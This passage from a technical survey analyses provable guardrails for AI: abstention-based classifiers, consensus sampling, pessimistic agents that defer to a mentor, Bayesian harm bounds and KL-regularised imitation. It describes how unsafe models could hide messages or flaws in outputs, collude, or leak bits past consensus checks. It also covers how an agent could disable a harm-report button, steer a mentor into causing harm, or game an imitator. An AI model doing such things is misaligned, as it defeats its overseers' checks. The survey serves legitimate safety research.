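The proof requires agreement among all the hypotheses that fit the data, and an ensemble contains only a few of them. Suppose ten value models have thresholds at random points in the gap, and the owner's true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The true threshold has a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the range of the models' thresholds. If it does, all ten models will give the same wrong answer in some cases, even though the true hypothesis was in the class they came from.

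For some classes, a program can check every hypothesis without listing them. El-Yaniv and Wiener do this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. Their program adds the new case to the training data with one label, then with the other. If a linear classifier can fit the data in each case, the program abstains.

*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) applies the same idea to the last stage of an image classifier. The method assumes a limit on how fast the network's score for a label can change as its internal representation of the image changes. Given a few labelled images, it works out which labels are still possible for each other image and makes a prediction only if one label remains.

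On a set of 10,000 images in ten categories, Khosravani's method could answer for 80% after seeing labels for 50, chosen so that their neighbourhoods covered as many other images as possible. With 50 random images it could answer for 51%. These figures depend partly on the representations, which came from a network already trained on a separate labelled set. More labels didn't always help. On images of house numbers, with labels selected the same way, the share it could answer for fell from 78% to 61% as the number of labels rose tenfold, because each new set of labels also changed the trained layer and the limits used to certify it. The method guarantees that all the permitted classifiers agree, but whether they are correct depends on further assumptions.

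### When coverage disappears

For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$, coverage is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big(|F|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

With 100 hypotheses and 1,000 examples, the rule answers at least 92.8% of cases, with 95% confidence. The matching bound for a learner that must always answer depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, and limits its error to 0.76%. So doubling the number of hypotheses roughly doubles the guaranteed limit on abstention but barely changes the limit on error. El-Yaniv and Wiener also constructed cases in which abstention grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses, so a better proof couldn't remove this dependence.

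Most interesting classes are infinite, and for those the important quantity is the star number. It is the largest number of cases $x_1,\dots,x_s$ for which the class contains a base hypothesis $h_0$ and $s$ others, where $h_i$ differs from $h_0$ on $x_i$ and on none of the other listed cases. When $h_0$ is true, the labels of the other listed cases can't rule out $h_i$, so the system has to see the label of $x_i$. Thresholds have a star number of 2, because moving a threshold slightly can change the label of only the nearest case on either side.

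If the star number is $\mathfrak{s}$, Hanneke proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of cases left undecided is at most

$$\frac{1}{m}\Big(21\,\mathfrak{s} + 16\ln\frac{3}{\delta}\Big)$$

The bound is loose. For thresholds and 1,000 examples, it is 11% at 95% confidence, while the expected share of undecided cases is 0.2%. But the bound shows that any class with a finite star number becomes almost fully decidable with enough data, whatever distribution the cases come from.

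Many common classes have an infinite star number, and a small change to the photograph example produces one. Suppose the assistant knows only that the owner would part with any near-duplicate, except perhaps those from one stretch of time, such as a holiday. If the owner would in fact part with all of them, every label the assistant sees is "delete". But a short stretch could still fall between any two labelled photographs, so for every unlabelled photograph, the owner would want to keep it under some hypothesis that fits the labels. The assistant therefore never deletes an unlabelled photograph without asking, however many labels it collects.

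Setting a minimum length for the stretch restores coverage, but slowly. If the stretch must last at least a day and the photographs are spread evenly over ten years, about 74% of the archive is still undecided after 3,650 labels and about 4% after 18,250. A learner that simply followed the labels would have been right from the start. The agreement rule takes longer because, to be certain, it has to check every small exception that somebody might have.

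Linear classifiers also have an infinite star number. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution on which the coverage for linear classifiers is zero. The cases lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true classifier is a line between them. Because each arc is curved, a line can always separate a single unlabelled point from its labelled neighbours, so the classifiers that fit the labels disagree on every unlabelled point.

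Coverage may be higher on ordinary data. The same paper proves that linear classifiers approach full coverage when the cases come from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. But the number of examples needed to pin down the remaining hypotheses may then grow like $(\log m)^d$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of features. With five features and a million examples, this is about half a million, already too large for the bound to guarantee anything, and reward models for language models use thousands of features.

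### When cases don't arrive at random

These coverage results assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Li, Littman and Walsh's "knows what it knows" framework, on which MIRI modelled its ambiguity proposal, drops that assumption and lets cases arrive in any order. The learner sees the correct label whenever it abstains. With a finite set of $n$ hypotheses, it abstains only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so the label it then sees eliminates at least one of them. It can therefore abstain at most $n-1$ times.

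The same approach can fail for thresholds, because an adversary can keep presenting the case in the middle of the gap. Each label halves the gap without closing it, so the learner abstains for as long as the adversary continues. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, a page from an online reference on AI alignment, notes that such guarantees are hard to prove for anything richer than a small set of experts or linear predictors.

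Few real streams are entirely adversarial. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) studied a stream in which most cases come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary may insert a case of its choosing in any round. Inserted cases are correctly labeled, but the learner isn't told which cases they are. The learner's error is the number of wrong answers plus the number of abstentions on cases from the fixed distribution. Abstaining on an inserted case doesn't count.

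For thresholds, inserted cases don't harm the plain agreement rule, because a correct label can only shrink the set of remaining hypotheses. Over 10,000 natural cases, the rule would abstain fewer than 20 times on average and never be wrong. But for classes like the unknown stretch of time, the rule abstains forever even without an adversary.

Goel and colleagues deal with these by giving up complete certainty. Their learner abstains in some uncertain cases but answers in others, where it would learn a lot from a mistake. When the learner knows the distribution of natural cases, its total error over $T$ rounds is at most on the order of $d^2 \log T$, however many cases the adversary inserts, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible combination. The unknown stretch of time has a VC dimension of 2, even though its star number is infinite.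 When the learner doesn't know the distribution, they have results only for simpler classes. For classes with a VC dimension of 1, the error is on the order of $\sqrt{T \log T}$.

So a system can keep high coverage on rich classes and in partly hostile conditions if its operators accept a small number of errors. Whether they should depends on how much harm a single error could do. A few wrongly deleted photographs may be tolerable, but a guarantee that allows a few errors is not very reassuring when one mistake could do large, irreversible harm.

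### Consensus sampling

A text or image generator has far more than two possible answers. Given a request, it assigns a probability to every possible output and then draws one. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends the idea of agreement to generators. Several generators agree on an output when each could plausibly have produced it. The main threat the paper addresses is a model that hides a secret message or a security flaw in output that looks ordinary. In some cases, nobody can detect what is hidden by inspecting the output alone.

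The method takes $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and draw an output $y$ from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$, and sort these from lowest to highest as $p_{(1)}(y) \le \dots \le p_{(k)}(y)$.
3. Return $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}(y)}$$

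If $R$ rounds pass without an output being returned, the system abstains.

If $s = 2$ and three models assign probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 to an output, the two lowest average 0.015 and all three average 0.02, so the system returns the output 75% of the time. If one model instead assigns it 0.3 and the others assign it 0.0001 and 0.0002, the system returns it only 0.15% of the time.

The safety proof is short. The chance that a round returns $y$ is the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it. The denominator cancels, leaving the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities. That can't be more than the average over any particular $s$ models, including the safest $s$. Adding this up over every output in an unsafe set $U$, and over at most $R$ rounds, gives

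$$P(\text{unsafe output}) \;\le\; R \times (\text{average risk of the safest } s \text{ models})$$

A model's risk is the probability that it produces something in $U$. The bound holds for every set $U$, so nobody has to define what counts as unsafe. It also holds regardless of how the other $k-s$ models behave.

The bound multiplies the safe models' risk by $R$, so it is low only if their risk is very low. Over 44 rounds, the bound is 44 in a million if each safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe output, but 44% if each has a 1% chance. Kalai and colleagues think the method is best suited to harms that a safe model would almost never cause, such as deliberately planting a flaw in code.

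How often the system abstains depends on how much the models have in common. Let $Z$ be the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities, added up over all possible outputs. A single round returns something with probability $Z$, so the chance of abstaining is exactly

$$(1-Z)^R$$

An unsafe model could try to force abstention by giving a probability of zero to everything the safe models are likely to produce. With a safe majority, this can work only up to a point. Define the overlap of the safe models as

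$$\Delta = \sum_y \min_{i \text{ safe}} p_i(y)$$

which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. With three models of which two are safe, only one model can fall below both safe ones, so the second-lowest probability is always at least the smaller of the two safe ones. It follows that $Z \ge \Delta/2$. If the overlap is 0.2, then $Z$ is at least 0.1 and the chance of abstaining is at most $0.9^R$.

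| Rounds allowed ($R$) | Chance of abstaining, at most | Risk compared with the safe models, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 times |
| 10 | 35% | 10 times |
| 22 | 9.8% | 22 times |
| 44 | 1.0% | 44 times |

Kalai and colleagues also prove that any other method that abstains no more often than this one must have a higher worst-case risk.

With $s = 1$, the system considers only the lowest probability, so one safe model is enough for the safety bound, but any one model can veto every output and force the system to abstain every time. A higher $s$ prevents this but requires assuming that more of the models are safe.

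### The image test, and why long text is harder

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 short image prompts, such as a horse running through a meadow. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a made-up credit card number in each of its images. Consensus sampling never returned an image from the third source, while picking a source at random would return one a third of the time.

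| Rounds allowed ($R$) | Abstained | Expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% |

With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe images extends up to 12%. The test was also easy, because both ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and the third source gave their images a probability of zero. $Z$ is therefore one half, which is used to calculate the last column. The observed rates are consistent with that column, given the small sample. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check. It shows that the procedure runs as designed on a real image model, but it can't show how much two independently built safe models would overlap.

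Two models' distributions over long texts would probably overlap very little. Suppose the models differ only in how often they choose the first of two punctuation options, which one model does 60% of the time and the other 40%. The overlap is 0.8 for one choice. If the choices are independent, it falls to about 0.04 after 100 choices and below one in 10,000 after 500. The system would then abstain almost every time, even if the two models were equally safe and wrote equally good answers.

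Real models may do somewhat better, because a good language model tends to continue the conventions already in a text. But Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas, Kakade and Barak in which even models trained the same way overlapped little. They call low overlap a crucial limitation and suggest ways around it. For instance, a small, trusted model could write the final text while larger models supply short hints or check the result. They also consider multiplying every acceptance probability by a constant and capping the result at 1. This makes abstention rarer but weakens the safety bound by the same factor.

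Requiring agreement works better for short answers. When the only possible outputs are "yes" and "no", differences of style don't affect how much two models' output probabilities overlap, so the overlap exactly measures their agreement. A verdict on a proposed action is a yes-or-no output, so requiring several models to agree on whether to approve a plan should lead to far less abstention than requiring them to be about equally likely to write it.

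### Replacing abstention with a forced choice

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It keeps the outputs it rejects, and if all $R$ rounds fail, it shortlists up to $s$ of them with the highest acceptance probabilities. It then adds up the $k-s$ highest probabilities that the models assigned to each shortlisted output and returns the output with the largest total.

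This adds a term to the safety bound. If $\rho$ is the chance that a forced choice is unsafe, the risk is at most

$$R \times (\text{average risk of the safe models}) + (1-Z)^R \rho$$

The paper treats the second term as negligible because $(1-Z)^R$ shrinks quickly as $R$ grows. That is true if $Z$ is reasonably large. With $Z = 0.1$ and ten rounds, the system makes a forced choice 35% of the time. With $Z = 0.001$, as might happen with long text, it would do so 96% of the time, even with 44 rounds, and the bound would be almost uninformative. The tie-breaking step is also questionable. With three models and $s = 2$, the system picks whichever shortlisted output has the highest probability under any single model, and that model may be the unsafe one.

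The paper compares the two methods in simulations with 8,000 repetitions. It builds the safe models' probabilities from the outputs of real language models on tests of harmful requests, and alters those probabilities to simulate unsafe models.

| Unsafe models in a minority | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
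| Reliable Consensus Sampling | 83% | 17% | 0% |

The paper presents this as a large gain in safety because four times as many answers come from safe models, but the number of answers from unsafe models also doubles. When the unsafe models collude, the new method returns an answer from one of them in 32% of all runs, compared with 16% for the original. The original also does badly in this case. It abstains in 83% of runs and returns a safe model's answer in only about 1%, so more than 90% of its answers come from unsafe models. This measure is rough, because an unsafe model can produce a harmless answer that the safe models would have been just as likely to give. The choice between the methods still depends mostly on what happens when the system abstains. If a person or a trusted routine can take over, an abstention does little damage. The paper argues that abstention is unacceptable in ordinary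 tasks such as medical diagnosis, but a doctor who lacks the expertise for a case would normally refer the patient to someone else.

### Wrong model classes, repeated use and gradual harm

All the guarantees in this section depend on an assumption about which models are in the set. Suppose the owner of the archive has a similarity threshold for duplicates but also wants to keep every photograph of a late grandmother, who appears in 1% of pairs. No similarity threshold can express this. There is a 37% chance that none of the 99 labelled pairs shows her, in which case every remaining hypothesis agrees that her near-duplicates can be deleted, and the assistant deletes them without asking. More labelled pairs without her make this worse, because they narrow the range of similarity in which the assistant would ask. If a labelled pair does show her, it may contradict every threshold and leave no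 hypotheses, in which case the assistant can at least tell that its assumptions are wrong.

In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv studied what abstention can achieve when no hypothesis in the class is perfect. Their learner can match the best hypothesis in the class on the cases it answers. Matching it doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since the best threshold would still delete the grandmother. Their exact method is hard to compute, so they tested an approximation.

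Consensus sampling has a similar weakness, because if every model gives an unsafe response to some prompt, the system will too. Kalai and colleagues think the method could help against a hidden trigger planted in a few of the models, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than $k-s$ of them. They expect it to help less against prompts that bypass models' safety training, since one such prompt often works on many models. These proofs don't establish how often models share mistakes, which is an empirical question.

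The bounds for consensus sampling also apply to one response at a time. At 44 rounds and a safe-model risk of one in a million, a single response has at most a 44 in a million chance of being unsafe, but the expected number of unsafe responses in 10,000 could be as high as 0.44. Information leaks add up in the same way. Kalai and colleagues prove that an unsafe model can pass at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits through one response, which is about 5.5 bits for 44 rounds. Each credit card number in the image test took 67 bits, so 13 responses would be enough to leak one at the maximum rate.

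Other harms come from a series of responses or actions rather than any single one. Suppose an assistant is sorting a burst of 200 photographs of a child running across a beach, each nearly identical to the next. It compares the first two and deletes the first, then compares the second and third and deletes the second, and so on until one photograph is left. The owner would have approved of each deletion on its own, and every value model agrees. To catch this, the models would have to judge the whole sequence, or at least compare each deletion with the original archive. Classification theory doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that the system's answers don't affect the inputs it receives next. Proofs about agents that act over time and can hand control to a mentor can't make that assumption.

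## Proofs about agents that plan for the worst plausible model

An agent that acts over time needs to predict what its actions will lead to and how people would judge the results. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, put both predictions into a single world-model, which uses everything that has happened so far to give probabilities for the next observation and reward. The reward is a number from 0 to 1 that is supposed to measure how good the result is, so each world-model contains a value model. Their agent holds many world-models and plans for the worst of the plausible ones. It can also hand any decision to a mentor, which may be a person or an existing policy that its operators trust.

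### How the pessimistic agent chooses

The agent starts with some belief in each world-model, meaning a probability that this model is the true one. After each observation, it multiplies every belief by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to 1. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the world-models by belief, and take them from the top until their combined belief exceeds a chosen share β.
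2. For each possible policy, find the lowest expected reward that any of these models gives it. Pick the policy for which this lowest figure is highest.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to belief, and work out the expected reward if that mentor acted in that world.
4. If this reward beats the agent's own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case figure is zero, let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

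If the agent assigns beliefs of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to three models, it plans with one model when β is 0.85, two when β is 0.95 and all three when β is 0.99. It applies maxmin to whole policies rather than single acts, so separate vetoes don't block a good package of acts.

The agent needs the sampling rule because pessimism discourages exploration. An agent that always assumes the worst about anything new would never find out that some new things are good. Deferring lets the agent learn from the mentor's choices, and it defers more often when the mentor might do much better. Suppose the agent's worst-case figure is 0.4 and the sampled figure for the mentor is 0.7. If the random margin is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15% chance of deferring.

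### Matching the mentor and respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the expected reward of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the chance of deferring falls to zero. Roughly, this is because any world-model that keeps a non-negligible probability must eventually agree with the true one about the consequences of the agent's own behaviour. In the long run, even the worst model in the planning set predicts those consequences almost correctly. They give no figure for how long this takes.

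Their safety result concerns unprecedented events, which are events that have not yet happened in the agent's history. An example would be the erasure of an original photograph that has no backup. For any such event $E$ that is simple enough to compute,

$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

where $w$ is the agent's initial belief in the true world-model and $c_E$ is a constant that depends on the event. Nobody has to name $E$ in advance or tell the agent that it is bad.

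The proof uses a twin of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No observation before $E$ can favour one model over the other, so the agent's belief in the twin stays at a fixed fraction $c_E$ of its belief in the true model. If β is high enough, the twin remains in the planning set, and any policy that would cause $E$ straight away has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then prefers some other policy or, if every policy scores zero, defers.

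The required β can be very close to 1. If the initial belief in the true model is 1% and the twin is a thousandth as probable, a 99% guarantee requires a β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take the first actions, so that belief in the true model has already risen when the agent takes over. A high β can also discourage useful actions, because the twin argument applies equally to good events, so an agent too pessimistic to be the first to erase an original will also be reluctant to be the first to restore a faded one.

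Another example shows that the guarantee does not stop the agent from setting up an unprecedented event that the mentor then causes. The mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for heads and ½ for tails. Whatever β is, the long-run share of heads stays above one half. An observer checking for bias will therefore eventually become 99% sure that the coin is unfair, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. Reaching 99% is an unprecedented event, so for β near 1 the agent is unlikely to take the step that causes it, and the mentor usually takes it instead. The agent skews the tally and defers to the mentor near the threshold, and the mentor's fair toss then takes the observer past 99%. Similarly, the guarantee would not rule out an assistant that moved original photographs into a folder the owner empties every Friday, leaving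 the owner to delete them.

### What these results assume

The proofs assume that the models the agent considers include the true world-model and a true model of the mentor. Cohen and Hutter make this easy to accept by letting the agent consider every model that a computer program could express, but no real computer could then do the calculation. A short list of models would make the calculation feasible but would probably leave out the true ones. The proofs also assume that rewards never fall below some positive minimum and that the mentor is available whenever the agent defers.

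The reward must also measure what the operators intended. Suppose the mentor once made a private album public by accident, and the owner, who hadn't noticed, gave the usual reward. This rules out the twin that predicts zero reward after publication. Because publication now has a precedent, the agent may publish albums whenever it expects a higher reward for doing so.

The comparison with the mentor is also weaker than it sounds. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that such guarantees measure the agent against what anyone could achieve from its current position. In their example, one of two unknown actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that picks the wrong one counts as a success from then on, since nobody in its position could do better. The safety result may still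 rule out this mistake, but the performance result doesn't count it.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar set of plausible models as a filter. Another system proposes actions, and a guardrail rejects any whose probability of harm might be too high. Each model gives its own probability of harm, and the guardrail has to act without knowing which model is true.

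It ranks the theories by belief and keeps each one whose belief is at least α times the combined belief of itself and all the theories above it. Its estimate of harm is the highest that any theory in this set gives:

$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \max_{i \,\in\, \text{set}} P_i(\text{harm})$$

If α is less than δ times the initial belief in the true theory, this inequality holds for every action at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. Rejecting actions whose estimate exceeds a threshold applies the same agreement rule to every theory plausible enough to be in the set.

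The guarantee works because belief in the true theory rarely falls far. Bad luck can lower it for a while, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal of this belief to a share price that never rises on average. If such a price had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its starting value, someone could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling if the price got there.

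Suppose there are three theories about a proposed action.

| Theory | Belief | Probability of harm | Belief ÷ combined belief of it and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 1 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.082 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

The belief-weighted average probability of harm is 0.043. The cautious estimate depends on α. The last column below is calculated with a starting belief of one third in each theory.

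| α | Theories in the set | Cautious estimate | Guarantee holds with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 0.001 | no guarantee |
| 0.05 | A, B | 0.3 | about 85% |
| 0.01 | A, B, C | 0.9 | about 97% |

If the guardrail rejects anything with more than a 5% chance of harm, it allows this action when it uses the average but blocks it when it uses the cautious estimate with α = 0.05 or 0.01. At α = 0.5, the cautious estimate is far less cautious than the average. Lowering α even slightly, from 0.021 to 0.019, admits Theory C and triples the estimate.

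Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for data that arrive as independent samples from one fixed source. It uses the probability of harm under the theory with the highest product of belief and harm. In the example that theory is B, so the estimate is 0.3. This bound holds only after an unknown amount of data has arrived. Another version, which holds from the start for any kind of data, divides the highest product by δ times the initial belief in the true theory. At 95% confidence this gives 1.44 in the example, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

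### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown payoffs. Each of the 10 arms had 10 yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features counted, and an arm's average payoff was the number of those features it had. The 1,024 possible lists were the theories. If a payoff exceeded a threshold, set at about the average payoff of a typical best arm, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so seeking reward made harm more likely. The agent played 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps with each guardrail and setting.

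With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. So this test gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious estimate to the average.

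The proof is little help in choosing α here. Each theory has a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, so the guarantee applies only if α is below about 0.001, which is near the end of the range where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. At larger values, the estimate was at or above the true probability of harm far more often than the theorem requires, mostly because it overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions. But for actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low when α was large.

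Even a guardrail with access to the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. Taking a 10% risk 25 times leads to an explosion 93% of the time. As with consensus sampling, limiting the risk of each action does little to limit the risk of a long series unless the total risk is also limited.

### Harm and harm as recorded

Learning about harm requires some record of it. Suppose the photograph owner presses a button whenever the assistant has done something harmful. One theory predicts a press whenever the owner has really been harmed. Another predicts a press whenever the record shows harm, however the entry got there. As long as the button works and the owner notices everything, the two theories make identical predictions, so more data won't change the ratio of the assistant's beliefs in them.

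The theory about real harm and the theory about recorded harm make different predictions only when the recording fails. If the assistant disables the button and then deletes the archive, the first theory predicts a press and the second does not. No press arrives, so the evidence counts against the theory about real harm, which is the one the owner would want the guardrail to use. The guardrail then gives that theory less weight, which makes later harm harder to block.

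Bengio and colleagues suggest using the cautious set to prevent the first failure. For a small enough α, both theories are probably still in the set until that failure occurs. If the theory about real harm counts tampering with the record as harmful, it can veto the action that disables the button. An average would weight that harm only by the probability assigned to the theory, which might be small. This is the best argument for a veto in their paper, because waiting for more evidence cannot help here. But the veto works only if the right theory is among the candidates and counts tampering as harm. It also does nothing about failures that have already happened, such as harms the owner never noticed.

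### Why an ordinary imitator is a weak anchor

Another way to restrain an agent is to keep its behaviour close to what a trusted person would do. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually penalise the model for moving away from a base model that imitates human text. They measure the distance by KL divergence, the average amount of evidence the agent's behaviour gives an observer that the agent, and not the base model, produced it.

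*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person it imitates. Suppose the owner would never erase an original, but the imitator has seen too few examples to be sure and gives this a 1% chance. The imitator's divergence from the owner, averaged over the owner's behaviour, is only about 0.01 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information). An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it. Yet the agent erases originals 1% of the time, and its divergence from the owner, averaged over the agent's behaviour, is infinite because the owner would never do this.

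Better imitation doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages over every program that might describe the person. For each such program, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and pursues maximum reward afterwards. Past data can't distinguish the two, so if the event and the reward are simple to describe, the imitator must assign the reward-seeking programs a noticeable probability. If that probability is one in a million, an agent can follow a reward-seeking policy for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, or 14 nats. More training data help only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented, and they prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

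Twins like these protect the pessimistic agent, because a twin that predicts disaster can stop the agent from causing the event. But in an imitator that averages over models, they make bad behaviour slightly probable, and an agent that seeks reward can then amplify that behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat with a student, played by the base model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive, and it had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from the same base model. With the larger budget, it learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the sentiment scorer rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model assigned high probability to more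 silence because the transcript already showed that pattern.

A budget of 10 nats roughly allows an agent to adopt behaviour that the base model gives a 1 in 22,000 chance. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly ignores the student. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the untrained base model over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Making the conversation longer without raising the total budget did not make the silences less frequent. The experiment supports the claim that an agent with a small budget can push an imitator into simple, unusual behaviour. It doesn't test whether policies with near-maximum reward are generally simple, which the theory also requires.

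### The pessimistic imitator

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to replace the average with a minimum. The pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had defined in earlier work, keeps a set of plausible models of the person, chosen with the same α rule as the harm bound. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(x) = \min_{\nu \in \text{set}} \nu(x)$$

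These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask for help. Suppose one model gives captioning, deleting and publishing probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The imitator captions with probability 0.5, deletes with probability 0.3, asks for help with probability 0.2, and never publishes. Consensus sampling with $s = 1$ also takes the lowest probability, but it weights every model equally and does not learn which ones to drop.

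If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any agent within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore also within that divergence of the person. If the person would never erase an original, the imitator gives erasure a probability of zero, and an agent with any finite limit on its divergence from the imitator will never erase one.

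The drawback is that the models may disagree about everything, leaving no action available. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the sum, over all time steps, of the cubed probability of asking for help is finite. The rate of asking therefore falls towards zero, but it could fall slowly. If the probability at step $t$ were $t^{-0.4}$, for example, the sum of cubes would be finite, but the agent would still ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps.

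Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They think an ensemble might approximate it, but are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant explanations of the data.

### A guardrail built on an honest predictor

A guardrail also fails if its estimates of harm are dishonest. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a predictor that should make this unlikely. The predictor approximates Bayesian belief in statements in ordinary language. Its training data present most text as somebody's claim rather than as established fact. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, so it has no direct incentive to steer events through them.

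Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. For example, raising the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69 to the log-odds. This rule uses a single probability averaged over theories, which would be 4.3% in the earlier example, so Theory C would have no veto.

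Their main theorem is about how often training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm, over a whole deployment, by more than a chosen limit. It states that

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If predictors with random initial settings are grouped into narrow bands by their score on the training objective, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. But the paper gives no value for either and acknowledges that nobody can compute them directly in practice. Once the theorem assumes a limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$, the proof takes only a few lines,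 so the case for safety depends on informal arguments that both quantities are small.

The argument about $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is doubtful because all the estimates come from one network. If a single misconception, such as treating flattery as harmless, can cause all 10,000 errors, the share could be close to 1%.

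The theorem also measures danger by the ideal Bayesian belief given the training data, not by the truth. If the data don't reveal a hazard, even a predictor that matches this ideal will miss it. The framework assumes that withholding an answer is the safe default, and Bengio and colleagues say cases where abstaining is risky need separate analysis. They also have to assume that many individually acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable total. The proof does not cover misuse, adversarial queries or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

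### Asking for help in unfamiliar cases

The proofs so far assume that the agent initially gives the true model a nonzero probability. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces this with assumptions about the mentor. At each step, the agent sees a case and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The agent never observes an action's probability of avoiding catastrophe, and it aims to get through all $T$ steps almost as safely as the mentor would.

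The first proof shows that, in general, an agent cannot reliably avoid catastrophe if it asks its mentor about only a shrinking fraction of cases. Suppose that cases lie on a line divided into many short sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find the right action in the next. The agent must then guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but over a long enough run the risks add up to near-certain catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one.

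The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. It also assumes that the mentor's action in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case, with any loss of safety at most proportional to the distance between the two cases. The agent weights candidate policies by how well they match the mentor's answers. It follows a policy's suggestion only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar case. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

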